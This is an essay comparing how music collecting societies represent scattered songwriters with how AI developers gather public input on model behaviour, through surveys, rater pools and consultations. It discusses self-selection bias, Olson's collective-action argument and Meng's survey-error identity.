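# Representing Diffuse Stakeholders When Specifying Values for AI Systems: Lessons from Collecting Societies

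## Public input into AI values, and why collecting societies are a useful comparison

Companies that build AI systems have to decide how those systems behave when a user has given no particular instruction. Some now consult the public through surveys, paid raters, feedback forms and assemblies. They can ask only a few of the people their choices affect, and people who are organised or easy to reach tend to have more influence. Collecting societies have faced a similar problem for more than a century. They license the works of many creators together, collect the fees and pay them out, but they cannot monitor every song played in every bar.

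Political content shows the difficulty. A chatbot needs a default for requests to argue a political case, and the developer's choice affects everyone who uses the product, as well as many people who don't, such as a voter who receives a leaflet that a campaign drafted with it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four candidate answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written statement of how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

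So the survey was least reassuring about the kind of default for which a developer would most want public support. Every participant had to read English, which OpenAI lists as a source of selection bias, and OpenAI chose the prompts. Even a later round three or four times as large would reach only a few thousand people.

Most of those it would miss are diffuse stakeholders, the many scattered and unorganised people who each have a small stake in a decision. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that helps physicians take clinical notes. The patients don't use the model, but its mistakes affect them. Ziems and colleagues concede that there is no formula for deciding which of these indirect stakeholders a designer should put first.

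An organised group, by contrast, has a shared interest and a body, budget or network that can act for it. When the U.S. Copyright Office asked for comments on music licensing in 2025, it received over 5,000. More than 4,600 were nearly identical letters from songwriter members of ASCAP, the oldest American society for music performance, and a single joint comment represented over 6,800 songwriters at its rival BMI (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025). This was not improper, but a songwriter who belonged to neither society had to find the inquiry and write a letter alone. Whether a stakeholder is organised or diffuse also depends on the issue. A nurse with a strong union belongs to an organised group on pay but a diffuse one on chatbot defaults.

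### Three routes from people to a model

The most visible route is a specification, a written statement of how an AI model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which are the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, so an outsider's opinion can be considered if an employee proposes it. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI then trains its models to follow the document and tests them against it.

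The AI company Anthropic has tried a more direct approach, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Researchers gathered public preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned them into a "constitution" of plain-language principles, and fine-tuned a model to follow it.

Preference data offer another way in. These are records of which of two or more model answers people judged better. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the usual procedure, reinforcement learning with human feedback, in four steps:

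1. Human raters rank several possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where more than one person ranked the same answers, the developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer, including answers no rater ever saw.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the AI system so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

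Some newer methods skip the last two steps and train directly on the comparisons. Either way, a modest number of raters shapes replies to questions none of them considered.

The remaining route is feedback from users after release. OpenAI names public issues and feedback as one of four recurring sources of changes to the Model Spec, along with problems its own staff notice, changes in policy, and new products. It collects feedback through forms and reads public criticism. This channel is open to far more people than a survey is, but its sampling frame (the list or channel from which participants can come) includes only those who noticed a problem and reported it, which leaves out anyone who received a worse answer without knowing it.

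In practice the routes overlap. The 2025 survey gathered rankings, a form of preference data, and OpenAI used them to revise a specification.

### What a rater's judgement is for

Whether a skewed pool matters depends on what the developer wants from the people in it. A rater who marks one answer as better might be doing any of three jobs, which Coyne calls extension, evidence and authority. Developers often don't say which one they have in mind.

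Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne's clearest example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. An agreement rate with the researchers below 75% counted against a rater. Extension doesn't require raters to be representative of the public, and designers can overrule a rater they think is wrong.

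Under the evidence model, raters give designers information the designers lack. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, in which case expertise matters. It may also be what a community thinks, such as whether people find a phrase offensive, in which case the pool of raters works like an opinion poll. Polls normally use a representative sample, but only because it helps make the reading accurate. Coyne allows that a few people with an unusually good sense of community standards might also give an accurate reading.

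Authority is a different kind of role, in which the raters' choice gives the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if the developer thinks they chose badly. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Nobody elected it, and no member of the public agreed to its powers. Its claim to authority rests on random or representative selection and on the developer's willingness to defer. Representativeness therefore matters most in this role. If the group is skewed, the wrong people made the decision, whereas a skewed poll gives a poor estimate that a statistician can sometimes correct by reweighting.

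Coyne treats political controversy as a question of authority. The example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether the model should answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy that the fact doesn't settle.

OpenAI's survey did not meet that standard, and the company did not present it as binding. In internal reviews, OpenAI weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, product plans and dangers the survey could not reveal, such as mass manipulation. It adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about preferences, and OpenAI made the decisions. Coyne worries about developers who claim to give participants a larger role than this. If a company calls its raters representatives but screens and overrules them, the raters can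 seem responsible for a harmful answer even though the company kept nearly all the control.

One can reasonably doubt whether a random sample has any authority. Coyne relies on philosophers who would choose legislators by lot, which is a minority view, and presents the argument as plausible rather than conclusive. Coyne also accepts that a developer may sometimes use its own judgement on questions where reasonable people continue to disagree, which at least makes it clear who is responsible.

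### From joining a society to receiving a cheque

Owners of musical works in the United States have held the exclusive right to perform them in public since 1897, but for years the right was nearly useless. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations* (2025) recounts, theatres, dance halls and bars were too numerous and spread out for any one songwriter to bargain with them, or even to catch them using music without permission. The venues had no practical way to get permission from every songwriter. The remedy for this diffuseness on both sides was the performing rights organisation, a collecting society for the public performance of music. ASCAP became the first American one in 1914.

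A songwriter whose song has begun to get some radio play starts by signing an agreement that lets a society license her performance rights and collect her share of the money. The U.S. Copyright Office's *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid* lists four main American societies, but two of them, SESAC and GMR, take members by invitation only, so she may not be able to join the one she prefers. She also registers the song. At BMI, if any one of a song's writers or publishers registers it, all of them are credited.

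Her society adds the song to its repertory. Most of the society's customers buy a blanket licence, which lets them use every work in the repertory for one fee. The fee is usually a flat sum or a percentage of the customer's revenue, and it does not vary with how much of the music the customer plays. ASCAP licenses over 20 million works to hundreds of thousands of businesses, according to CISAC's *ASCAP Posts Record-Breaking $1.835 Billion in Revenue for 2024*.

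Then the society has to find out what people played. Streaming services send it detailed reports, and television producers send cue sheets, which list the music in a programme. Societies monitor radio, often through outside data companies. Bars, restaurants and shops typically report nothing. A society takes a census count, recording every use, where it can. Elsewhere it takes a sample count, recording some uses and scaling up. If it has no usable records, it uses proxy data from another setting, such as radio play to estimate what bars play. BMI told the Copyright Office that tracking every live performance would cost more than the extra royalties it would produce.

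Distribution rules turn those records into payments. ASCAP's members elect a board of 12 writers and 12 publishers, which sets the rules, according to ASCAP's own filing to the Copyright Office (ASCAP, 2025). Societies choose different rules. An American society may pay different amounts for a theme song and for background music, and some add bonuses for hits. The British society PRS for Music generally gives every use within one revenue source and period the same value, except for television and radio.

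Finally, the society deducts its costs and pays the songwriter, usually directly rather than through her publisher. ASCAP says it passes on 90 cents of every dollar. The size of her cheque depends on how popular her song is, but also on whether anyone was keeping a record in the places that played it.

### Matching the steps

Each stage has a rough counterpart when a developer consults the public.

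| Collecting society | Public input into AI | OpenAI's 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Membership: whose works the society can pay for | Participant: whose views can enter | About 1,000 people who could read English |
| Licence: which works and uses the deal covers | Question: what people can give a view on | Prompts that the company chose in advance |
| Record of use: which performances the society logs | Answer: which views the developer writes down | Rankings, written reasons and ratings of criteria |
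| Distribution rules: how logged uses become shares | Weight: how separate answers combine | A focus on preferences that the crowd shared |
| Payment: money to the member | Effect on the model: a new rule or a changed score | Staff adopted some proposals and deferred or set aside others |

Weighting is the step outsiders are least likely to notice. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used criteria from the same 2025 study. Participants had rated what a good answer should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own criteria. To score a model's answer against the full set, the researchers multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. At the same average rating, a criterion with sixteen raters therefore counts twice as much as one with a single rater. Each criterion that a participant added had only one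 rater, its author, because the study never showed it to anyone else.

The researchers also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, which they say "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. Using the fourth root is a choice, just as a bonus for hit songs is, and people with unusual views have good reason to care about it. Neither decision is sinister, and the researchers published the underlying data so that others could try different methods.

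The comparison is weakest at two of the steps. A bar that plays music without a licence risks a lawsuit, so it has to deal with the society. A developer can ignore a survey without that risk because participants hold no right that it needs to buy. At the last step, a society can divide money among its members, but a constitution that a majority chose also governs the model for users who disagreed with it, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out.

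No one seems to have proposed collecting societies as a model for public input into how AI behaves. The closest proposals concern copyrighted works and data. *Market Design for AI* (2026) cites ASCAP, BMI and similar bodies as precedents when discussing copyright and AI. It adds that these bodies often exist mainly to reduce bargaining costs, which its own theory does not treat as the main reason a pure property-rights system fails. *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026), from the Copyright Clearance Center, which is itself in the collective licensing business, recommends such licensing as a way to share the gains from generative AI. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* proposes that people organise the production and control of training data to regain bargaining power.

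Applying the idea to values is therefore new, and the caveat in *Market Design for AI* should apply here too. If the problem with public input is that developers can ignore it, a cheaper way to collect opinions will not help much.

The comparison is still worth making because collecting societies have left a long record of rules, figures and complaints. An unpaid songwriter can notice a missing cheque, but a person whose view never reached an AI developer has no similar sign that they were left out. In 2024 three members of Congress asked how accurately societies pay lesser-known artists and smaller publishers compared with famous artists and major publishers. Hardly anyone can yet answer the equivalent question about how accurately AI developers hear the views of lesser-known people and smaller groups compared with those of famous people and major organisations.

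### Five kinds of intermediary

A public-input intermediary is any body, panel or software that passes the public's wishes on to an AI developer. Five designs cover most of the possibilities.

- A developer-run survey is one in which the company picks the questions, recruits the participants and interprets the results. OpenAI's 2025 study is the model case.
- A randomly selected panel draws its members by lot, usually with adjustments so that they resemble the wider population, and asks them for a joint result. The nearest example is the constitution that, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, "a thousand representative Americans" co-wrote for Anthropic.
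- A standing membership body lasts from one decision to the next. People join it, and it answers to them through elections or the threat of leaving, as ASCAP does with its songwriters and publishers.
- An advocacy organisation speaks for a group whether or not everyone in the group has joined. In Music Creators North America's *MCNA submits comments on issues related to performing rights organizations* (2025), the signatories describe themselves as representing and advocating for hundreds of thousands of independent songwriters, composers and other music creators.
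- A software delegate is a program that predicts what a person or group would say and answers in their place. One relative of the idea, which Coyne discusses, is the "jury learning" of Gordon and colleagues (2022): it models each rater in a dataset separately, then leaves the developer to decide which groups sit on the simulated jury and in what proportions.

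## How organised and easily reached groups gain extra weight

All five kinds of intermediary depend on people supplying their views, and some people have much more reason to do so than others. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a proposed rule would earn ten firms $1 million each and cost ten million people $1 each, so that both sides have $10 million at stake. Suppose also that a campaign for or against the rule costs $500,000. Any one of the firms could pay for the whole campaign and still gain $500,000 if it worked. If all ten split the cost, each pays $50,000, and in such a small group everyone will notice who hasn't paid.

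The same campaign would cost the ten million people five cents each to save a dollar each. They will probably never fund it, even though they might all agree that it was worth the money. One person's five cents won't change the result, and anyone who keeps the money still saves the dollar if the others win. Even reading about the rule takes more than a dollar's worth of time.

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that the successful ones usually offer members something outsiders can't get, which he called a selective incentive, and that their lobbying is a by-product. Performing rights organisations fit this description well. A songwriter joins ASCAP to get her royalties, and ASCAP can then write to her whenever it wants support for a campaign. People who use a chatbot, or are indirectly affected by one, have no comparable reason to join anything.

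### Cheap campaigns and volunteer advocates

When Olson wrote, organising people meant paying for postage, meeting halls and salaries. Signing a letter online takes a minute, so perhaps scattered people can now organise almost for free. Some evidence supports this. Individuals sent 9,313 of the 10,068 published responses to the Trump administration's 2025 request for comments on its AI Action Plan, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis in which the US think tank IFP sorted the responses with AI.

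But easier participation helps organised groups too, and somebody still has to notice the request, write the letter and have a list of people to send it to. Which individuals took part also matters. About 95% of them wrote about AI and copyright, many about its effects on artists. An illustrator who fears losing commissions has far more than a dollar at stake. Someone who would only get a slightly better or worse chatbot is still in the position of Olson's ten million.

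Another objection is that charities, consumer groups and civil rights organisations campaign for people who have never joined or paid them. Olson's model assumes that people mostly act for their own gain, so it does not explain donors and volunteers well. Some laws now give affected people a formal role. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe a turn in American and European law towards participation by the groups that data and AI systems affect, which often represent historically marginalised communities.

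Advocates correct some of the imbalance, but they have to choose their causes, and they need money. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a study of the same American comments, lists limited funding among the difficulties of public-interest groups working on AI. Advocates also have to recognise a group before they can speak for it, and people rejected by a hiring algorithm are easier to recognise as a group than people who find a chatbot's default answers a little too cautious. Olson's argument therefore holds up as a prediction of which groups start with an advantage, but it does not predict which groups will win.

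### How modest advantages multiply

That advantage can enter at several points, and the effects multiply. A group's share of the input is:

**size × chance of being reached × chance of answering × contributions per person, divided by the same product added up over all groups**

In a hypothetical population of a million, 5% belong to an organised group. A consultation reaches 80% of that group and 50% of everyone else. Among the people reached, 20% of group members respond, compared with 2% of the others. Each group member who responds contributes ten times, perhaps by filling in several forms or commenting on successive drafts, while the other respondents average two contributions.

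| | Organised group | Everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Reached | 40,000 | 475,000 |
| Answering | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Contributions | 80,000 | 19,000 |
| Share of all contributions | 81% | 19% |

The figures are invented but plausible. Group members are 1.6 times as likely as outsiders to hear about the consultation and ten times as likely to answer once they have heard, and those who answer contribute five times as often. Together, these advantages give each member 80 times the weight of an outsider, so a group that makes up one in twenty people supplies four-fifths of the input.

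Correcting one factor alone still leaves the group overrepresented. If the organiser counts each person once, however often they write, the group's share falls to 46%, still nine times its share of the population. If the organiser instead advertises more widely and reaches 80% of everyone, the share falls only to 72%. Raising the outsiders' answering rate to 20% would lower the share most, to 30%, but is probably also the hardest change to make, because it means persuading people with little at stake to spend time on the question.

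The formula also treats everyone within a group as alike. But the 9,500 outsiders who answer are unlikely to be typical of the 940,500 who don't, so the result could be skewed even after a perfect correction for group membership.

### Why a bigger response does not fix a skewed one

Collecting more answers does not reduce the group's share if both answering rates rise in proportion. If both rates double in the example above, the organiser hears from 16,000 group members and 19,000 others, and the group still makes up 46% of the people who answered.

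The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact way to express the problem. Let *N* be the number of people in the population and *n* the number who answer. Record each person's opinion as a number, such as 1 for supporting a proposal and 0 for not supporting it. The error, meaning the average opinion among those who answered minus the average in the whole population, is then:

**error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ**

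Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering and holding the opinion. The middle term depends on the fraction of the population that did not answer, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how much people differ. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the identity by rewriting the error as the covariance between answering and opinion, divided by the fraction of people who answer. Because the rest of the derivation is algebra, the identity holds however the answers were collected, provided they are truthful.

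Suppose that everyone in the organised group supports a proposal and nobody else does, so true support is 5%. Counting each person once, the consultation puts support at 46%, about 41 percentage points too high. In Meng's terms, this error is the product of a correlation of about 0.25, a factor of 7.5 for the missing answers and a factor of 0.22 for the spread of opinion. When both answering rates double, the factor for missing answers falls to about 5.3, but the correlation rises to 0.36 because the same self-selection now operates on twice as many people. The error stays at 41 points, while the conventional margin of error shrinks because it depends on the number of answers, regardless of who gave them.

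Random selection works because it keeps the correlation very close to zero. When people select themselves, the correlation can be larger, and even one that looks negligible can make the results much less accurate. Meng used a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400.

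The figure of 400 comes from setting the average squared error of a random sample of *m* people, roughly σ²/*m*, equal to the squared error in Meng's identity. This gives *m* = (n/(N − n))/ρ². For 1% of a population and a correlation of 0.005, *m* is 0.0101 divided by 0.000025, or about 400. Because *m* depends on the fraction of the population that answers, the same number of responses gives less accuracy in a larger population at a given correlation. If a chatbot had a billion users and a million of them sent feedback, a correlation of 0.005 would make those responses only as accurate as about 40 randomly chosen ones.

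The COVID-19 vaccination campaign allowed a rare test of this on real surveys, because official records showed roughly how many American adults had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys with those records. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. In April 2021 it was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people, and by May it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 respondents per round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, run by the polling company Ipsos for the news site Axios, was about 4 points too high.

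Ipsos ran the smallest survey and took the most care over its sampling frame. It recruited its panel from a list of postal addresses and lent tablets to people who had no internet at home. The Census Bureau contacted only households for which it had an email address or mobile number, about 81% of its master list, and the Facebook survey could reach only Facebook users.

Statisticians often try to correct a skewed sample by weighting, which means counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey did this for age and gender but not for education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau did weight by education and race, yet its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Weighting can correct only for measured characteristics, and it assumes that people who answered resemble those in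 the same category who didn't.

Small surveys can still be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys and found that two also missed the official figure. A developer asking how a chatbot should handle an argument about abortion has no official figure to check against, so it couldn't tell a skewed result from a sound one.

Meng's identity concerns averages, so it does not apply when a developer is looking for failures that its own staff overlooked. One precise complaint can reveal such a failure, even if it comes from a very untypical user, so a large open feedback channel is useful for this purpose. The developer makes a mistake if it then treats the number of complaints as a measure of what its users think.

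### What a letter-writing campaign shows

The US Copyright Office's 2025 inquiry into performing rights organisations shows how much the apparent size of a campaign can depend on what one counts. Among other things, the Office asked whether the way the societies collect information about performances disadvantages lesser-known artists and smaller publishers. The 4,600 form letters from ASCAP members arrived as separate comments, while 6,800 BMI songwriters shared a single comment. ASCAP's campaign was therefore thousands of times larger than BMI's by number of comments, even though BMI's had almost 50% more names.

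BMI itself organised the songwriters' joint letter, according to *US review of BMI and ASCAP favours interests of organisations* (2025), a report in the music trade publication Complete Music Update. The letter responded to an inquiry that was partly about whether societies like BMI pay songwriters properly. The signatories complained that the inquiry had sided with businesses that wanted to pay less for music. They replied that a business has to pay for the music it uses however societies share out the money, and that they and BMI would welcome better records from businesses that were truly concerned.

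The letters are still decent evidence that many members agree with their society about the licensing dispute, since thousands of people signed them and a songwriter has an obvious interest in resisting lower fees. They are much weaker evidence about the membership as a whole, because the totals do not show how many members saw the request and ignored it. A songwriter might also oppose new regulation while suspecting that her own payments are wrong, and a letter that someone else drafted gives her no easy way to say both.

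One commenter, Terry McDaniel, suggested that lesser-known songwriters might have no way of knowing whether a society had paid them correctly. If so, even a perfectly representative poll of members would show whether they trust their society, but not whether its payments are accurate.

The campaigns also missed people who belong to no society. A consulting firm, Sound Music Cities, has collected data from several American cities suggesting that 45 to 60% of local music creators are unaffiliated. Many of them perform their own songs in small venues that pay for blanket licences, so they have a direct interest in where the money goes. But neither ASCAP nor BMI had a reason to write to them. Businesses on the other side organised too, with more than 450 small ones signing a single letter.

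The Copyright Office sensibly summarised arguments instead of adding up comments. It gave one sentence each to McDaniel's point and to the contrary experience of Richard Paul, an independent songwriter without big hits whose society paid him after he submitted his set lists. The societies that responded denied that their methods hurt lesser-known artists, while some venues and artists' advocates disagreed, partly because of the proxy data the societies use. Summarising arguments removes most of the benefit of sending the same letter 4,600 times, but it doesn't show how common each view is.

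### Who answers official questions about AI

Respondents to open government consultations on AI select themselves, as they do with a developer's public feedback form. The UK's consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, drew 11,520 responses. It offered four options, including the government's preferred one, which would have let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports that 88% of those who used the online form wanted to require licences in all cases. Only 3% chose the government's preferred option, while 7% wanted no change and 0.5% wanted a broad exception without an opt-out.

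More than 3,000 responses came from templates that interested organisations had distributed, but these can account for little of the lopsided result. Even if every one was an online vote for compulsory licensing, removing them all would leave support above 80%. Who took part had a larger effect, and the department acknowledges that the figures partly reflect the heavy response from individual creators and the creative industries.

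According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most consultation responses reflected the views of right holders and the creative industries, and a smaller number reflected those of the technology sector. Researchers and cultural organisations that use AI also replied, but the government warns that they may not represent the full range of sectors that use it. Olson would have predicted roughly this pattern, since a firm that uses AI for its invoices is unlikely to spend time on copyright policy.

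The response still carried weight. In March 2026 the government abandoned its preferred option, citing strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' policies. The issue had also become prominent in Parliament while the consultation was open, so it is hard to tell how much the 88% contributed to the decision.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, went through several rounds of consultation. The AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 to a survey on the first draft and 336 to a survey on the second. The European Commission says more than 1,000 people took part in the drafting process. These totals don't show who stopped answering, but repeated rounds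 are a common reason that contributions per person differ, because an organisation with policy staff can answer every time.

The American AI Action Plan request has the most detailed counts, and they illustrate how much depends on the categories:

| Count of the 10,068 published responses | Result |
|---|---|
| IFP | 9,313 from individuals, about 40% of them anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym |
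| Carvão and colleagues | 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, 9,318 from "civil society", 485 discarded |

The "civil society" category in the second count includes individuals and charities, but also trade associations and large companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase. A reader who saw only the label could easily overestimate how much of the response came from public-interest groups. NITRD, the federal programme that published the responses, removed duplicates, so a campaign using identical letters might add little to either count.

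The responses came from people and organisations that chose to comment, not from a random sample, so they aren't statistically representative, although Carvão and colleagues call them "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". Individuals' overwhelming focus on copyright suggests that people with that concern were much more likely to respond. The comments are a much better record of the arguments that companies and campaigners wanted the government to hear, which is what most of the study examines.

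Individuals lost much of their numerical advantage when analysts filtered the responses. IFP judged over 90% of the individual submissions to be extremely short and without substance, and picked out 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain serious policy ideas. Carvão and colleagues used a language model to discard comments without useful policy input, including one that read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" This filter is reasonable for finding detailed proposals but ill-suited to finding out what people want, because it discarded a clearly stated preference.

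The large number of comments about copyright did not produce a policy on it. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from a professional association for privacy specialists, compared the finished plan with the 755 comments from organisations. The plan took up several of their common requests, including investment in AI education and energy infrastructure. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented had raised copyright, as had many organisations. President Trump talked about copyright when announcing the plan, but the plan did not mention it.

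## Who is admitted, and who may speak for outsiders

Joining ASCAP was once much harder than commenting on the American AI plan, which anyone with an internet connection could do. ASCAP's articles of association originally required members to be professional songwriters with at least five published works, and publication usually meant sheet music from an established firm. Many country and blues writers never met that condition, because their songs spread through records and live performance. The rule did not mention genre or race, and W. C. Handy, who wrote "St. Louis Blues", was a member from the 1920s. But Jelly Roll Morton, one of the best-known jazz composers in the country, was not admitted until 1939.

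Writers neglected by ASCAP gained an alternative in 1939, when radio broadcasters founded BMI because ASCAP wanted much higher fees from them. For about ten months of 1941, the big networks played no ASCAP songs. BMI needed music quickly, and these writers were available. From 1940 it signed publishers with country, Latin and blues catalogues, and it was well placed when rhythm and blues became popular. The sociologist Richard Peterson, in *Why 1955?* (1990), treats BMI as one of several causes of the change in American popular music, alongside new record formats and a large increase in the number of radio stations.

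The US government had meanwhile sued both societies under antitrust law. ASCAP settled in 1941 under a consent decree, a court order that barred it from requiring applicants to have more than one published work. An amended decree in 1950 ordered it to admit any writer who had one. BMI's 1966 decree imposed a similar duty and also counted commercially recorded songs, which helped writers who had never sold sheet music. These decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI, so SESAC and GMR can still choose their members by invitation.

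### Writers who still belong to no society

Some creators don't join a collecting society even when membership is open. Sound Music Cities estimates that 45 to 60% of local creators are unaffiliated, but the estimate reached the US Copyright Office in a comment from the RITE Royalties Coalition, which was advocating a position. The comment refers to "local creatives", which may include performers and producers who write no songs and so have nothing for a songwriters' society to collect. The estimate is a reason to suspect that many eligible creators haven't joined, but it is a poor measure of how many.

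The National Independent Venue Association added that, according to its own unpublished study, the artists on stage wrote 94% of the songs performed in small venues. It said many of these artists belonged to no society. If both claims are even roughly right, much of the money small venues pay for blanket licences goes to people whose songs nobody played there.

The First Church of Christ, Scientist, which buys music licences, pointed out that no copyright owner has to join a society. A business could therefore buy a licence from every society in the country and still infringe the rights of an owner who hasn't joined one.

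### Licensing the works of people who never joined

The Nordic countries dealt with this in the early 1960s, initially for broadcasting. Under extended collective licensing, a society can license works by people who never joined it. It works like this:

1. The society collects permissions from its members for a particular type of work and use.
2. A public authority, or the law itself, accepts that the society represents enough of the relevant owners.
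3. The society negotiates a licence with a user, such as a broadcaster or a library.
4. The law extends that licence to similar works by non-members.
5. Non-members receive the same treatment as members, and any of them can withdraw their works.

Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows member states to adopt this system but doesn't oblige them to. They may use it only in "well-defined areas of use" where getting permission from each owner is "typically onerous and impractical", to the point that a licence is unlikely. The article then sets four safeguards:

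- The society must be "sufficiently representative of rightholders in the relevant type of works", and of the rights it is licensing, in the country concerned. The permissions it holds are the basis for judging this.
- All owners must receive equal treatment, including in the terms of the licence.
- Owners who have not authorised the society may "at any time easily and effectively exclude their works".
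- Publicity must begin a reasonable time before anyone uses the works under the licence, though nobody has to notify each owner individually.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Under its recitals, governments should consider, among other things, whether a significant number of the relevant owners have given the society a mandate. Even a numerical threshold would be hard to apply, because a society knows how many illustrators have joined it but nobody has a list of all those who haven't.

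In November 2024, Spain's culture ministry proposed a decree under which collecting societies could grant extended licences for training general-purpose AI models. Creators' groups objected, partly because they did not accept that the societies spoke for everyone whose work would be licensed. The ministry withdrew the proposal in January 2025, so no authority had to decide whether a particular society was representative enough.

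An American court considered a similar question in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2011). The Authors Guild and a group of publishers had agreed a settlement with Google that would have created a registry to license millions of out-of-print books, including those by authors who had taken no part in the case, unless they opted out. Academic authors objected that they mostly wanted people to read their books, whereas the Guild was mainly interested in income. Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement. He saw a substantial question about whether the two groups' interests conflicted, noted that some 6,800 people had opted out, and suggested that an opt-in arrangement would remove many of the objections. Counting authors would not have revealed the possible conflict, because the academics were authors too.

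### Who rates the answers

AI developers have no comparable legal test to pass. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the public documentation for six model series from five companies and found few details about how the companies select the people who rate answers, or how those people's backgrounds might affect the results. Two published research datasets come with much fuller accounts of recruitment.

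The earlier one is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers for it in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They matched their British and American samples to census data on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies with quotas, because Europeans and North Americans would otherwise have taken most of the places. The participants were born in 75 countries but were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

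Kirk and colleagues also tested how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They let small groups of participants pick a favourite model, then used the whole sample's ratings to estimate how well that choice would suit other people. In the American data, larger representative groups tended to choose better than smaller ones, and groups of 100 men chose worse for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the population on average but worse for non-white participants, so a developer looking only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white group.

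Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice when shown alongside three others, and better recruitment can't remove that disagreement among participants.

Researchers at Meta built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
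|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where from | Born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Pay per hour | £9 | $28–90, depending on country and education |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People in groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473, in the UK and US | 2,215, across all five countries |

Its first wave, in spring 2025, missed its demographic targets badly. Of the Indian participants, 78% were men and 86% were under 35. In France, fewer than 2% were 55 or older. Zhang and colleagues found that older people had great difficulty with the rating software and often needed help over a video call, so the poorly designed interface was affecting who could take part.

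They repaired the dataset by recruiting more participants, which raised the total from 3,196 to 3,603, and by using an algorithm designed for citizens' assemblies to select balanced groups within each country. After the first wave, they could select such groups for only three countries because France and Italy had too few older participants.

The balancing covered age, gender and ethnicity, but not education. In the balanced Indian group from the first wave, 96% had completed post-secondary education. All participants needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the researchers wanted written explanations in English, even from people rating answers in Hindi or Portuguese.

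The same team had surveyed 15,000 people across the five countries through the polling company YouGov, using samples that matched each national population on education and region as well. Each person in that survey judged answers to 20 prompts, whereas a typical Community Alignment participant completed 26 conversations. This suggests that the workload partly explains the skew, and that a developer could check the views of a small, heavily used group of raters against a short survey of a broader group.

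A more basic limitation is whom the sample was meant to represent. Zhang and colleagues wanted participants who resembled each country's users of generative AI. Their balanced Indian group came within about five percentage points of that target, with 73% of participants under 35 and only 2% aged 55 or older. The target is sensible for deciding how chatty a chatbot should be, but poor for deciding whether it should write campaign leaflets, since many of the people who receive the leaflets don't use the chatbot. By contrast, 16% of PRISM's participants had never knowingly used a language model.

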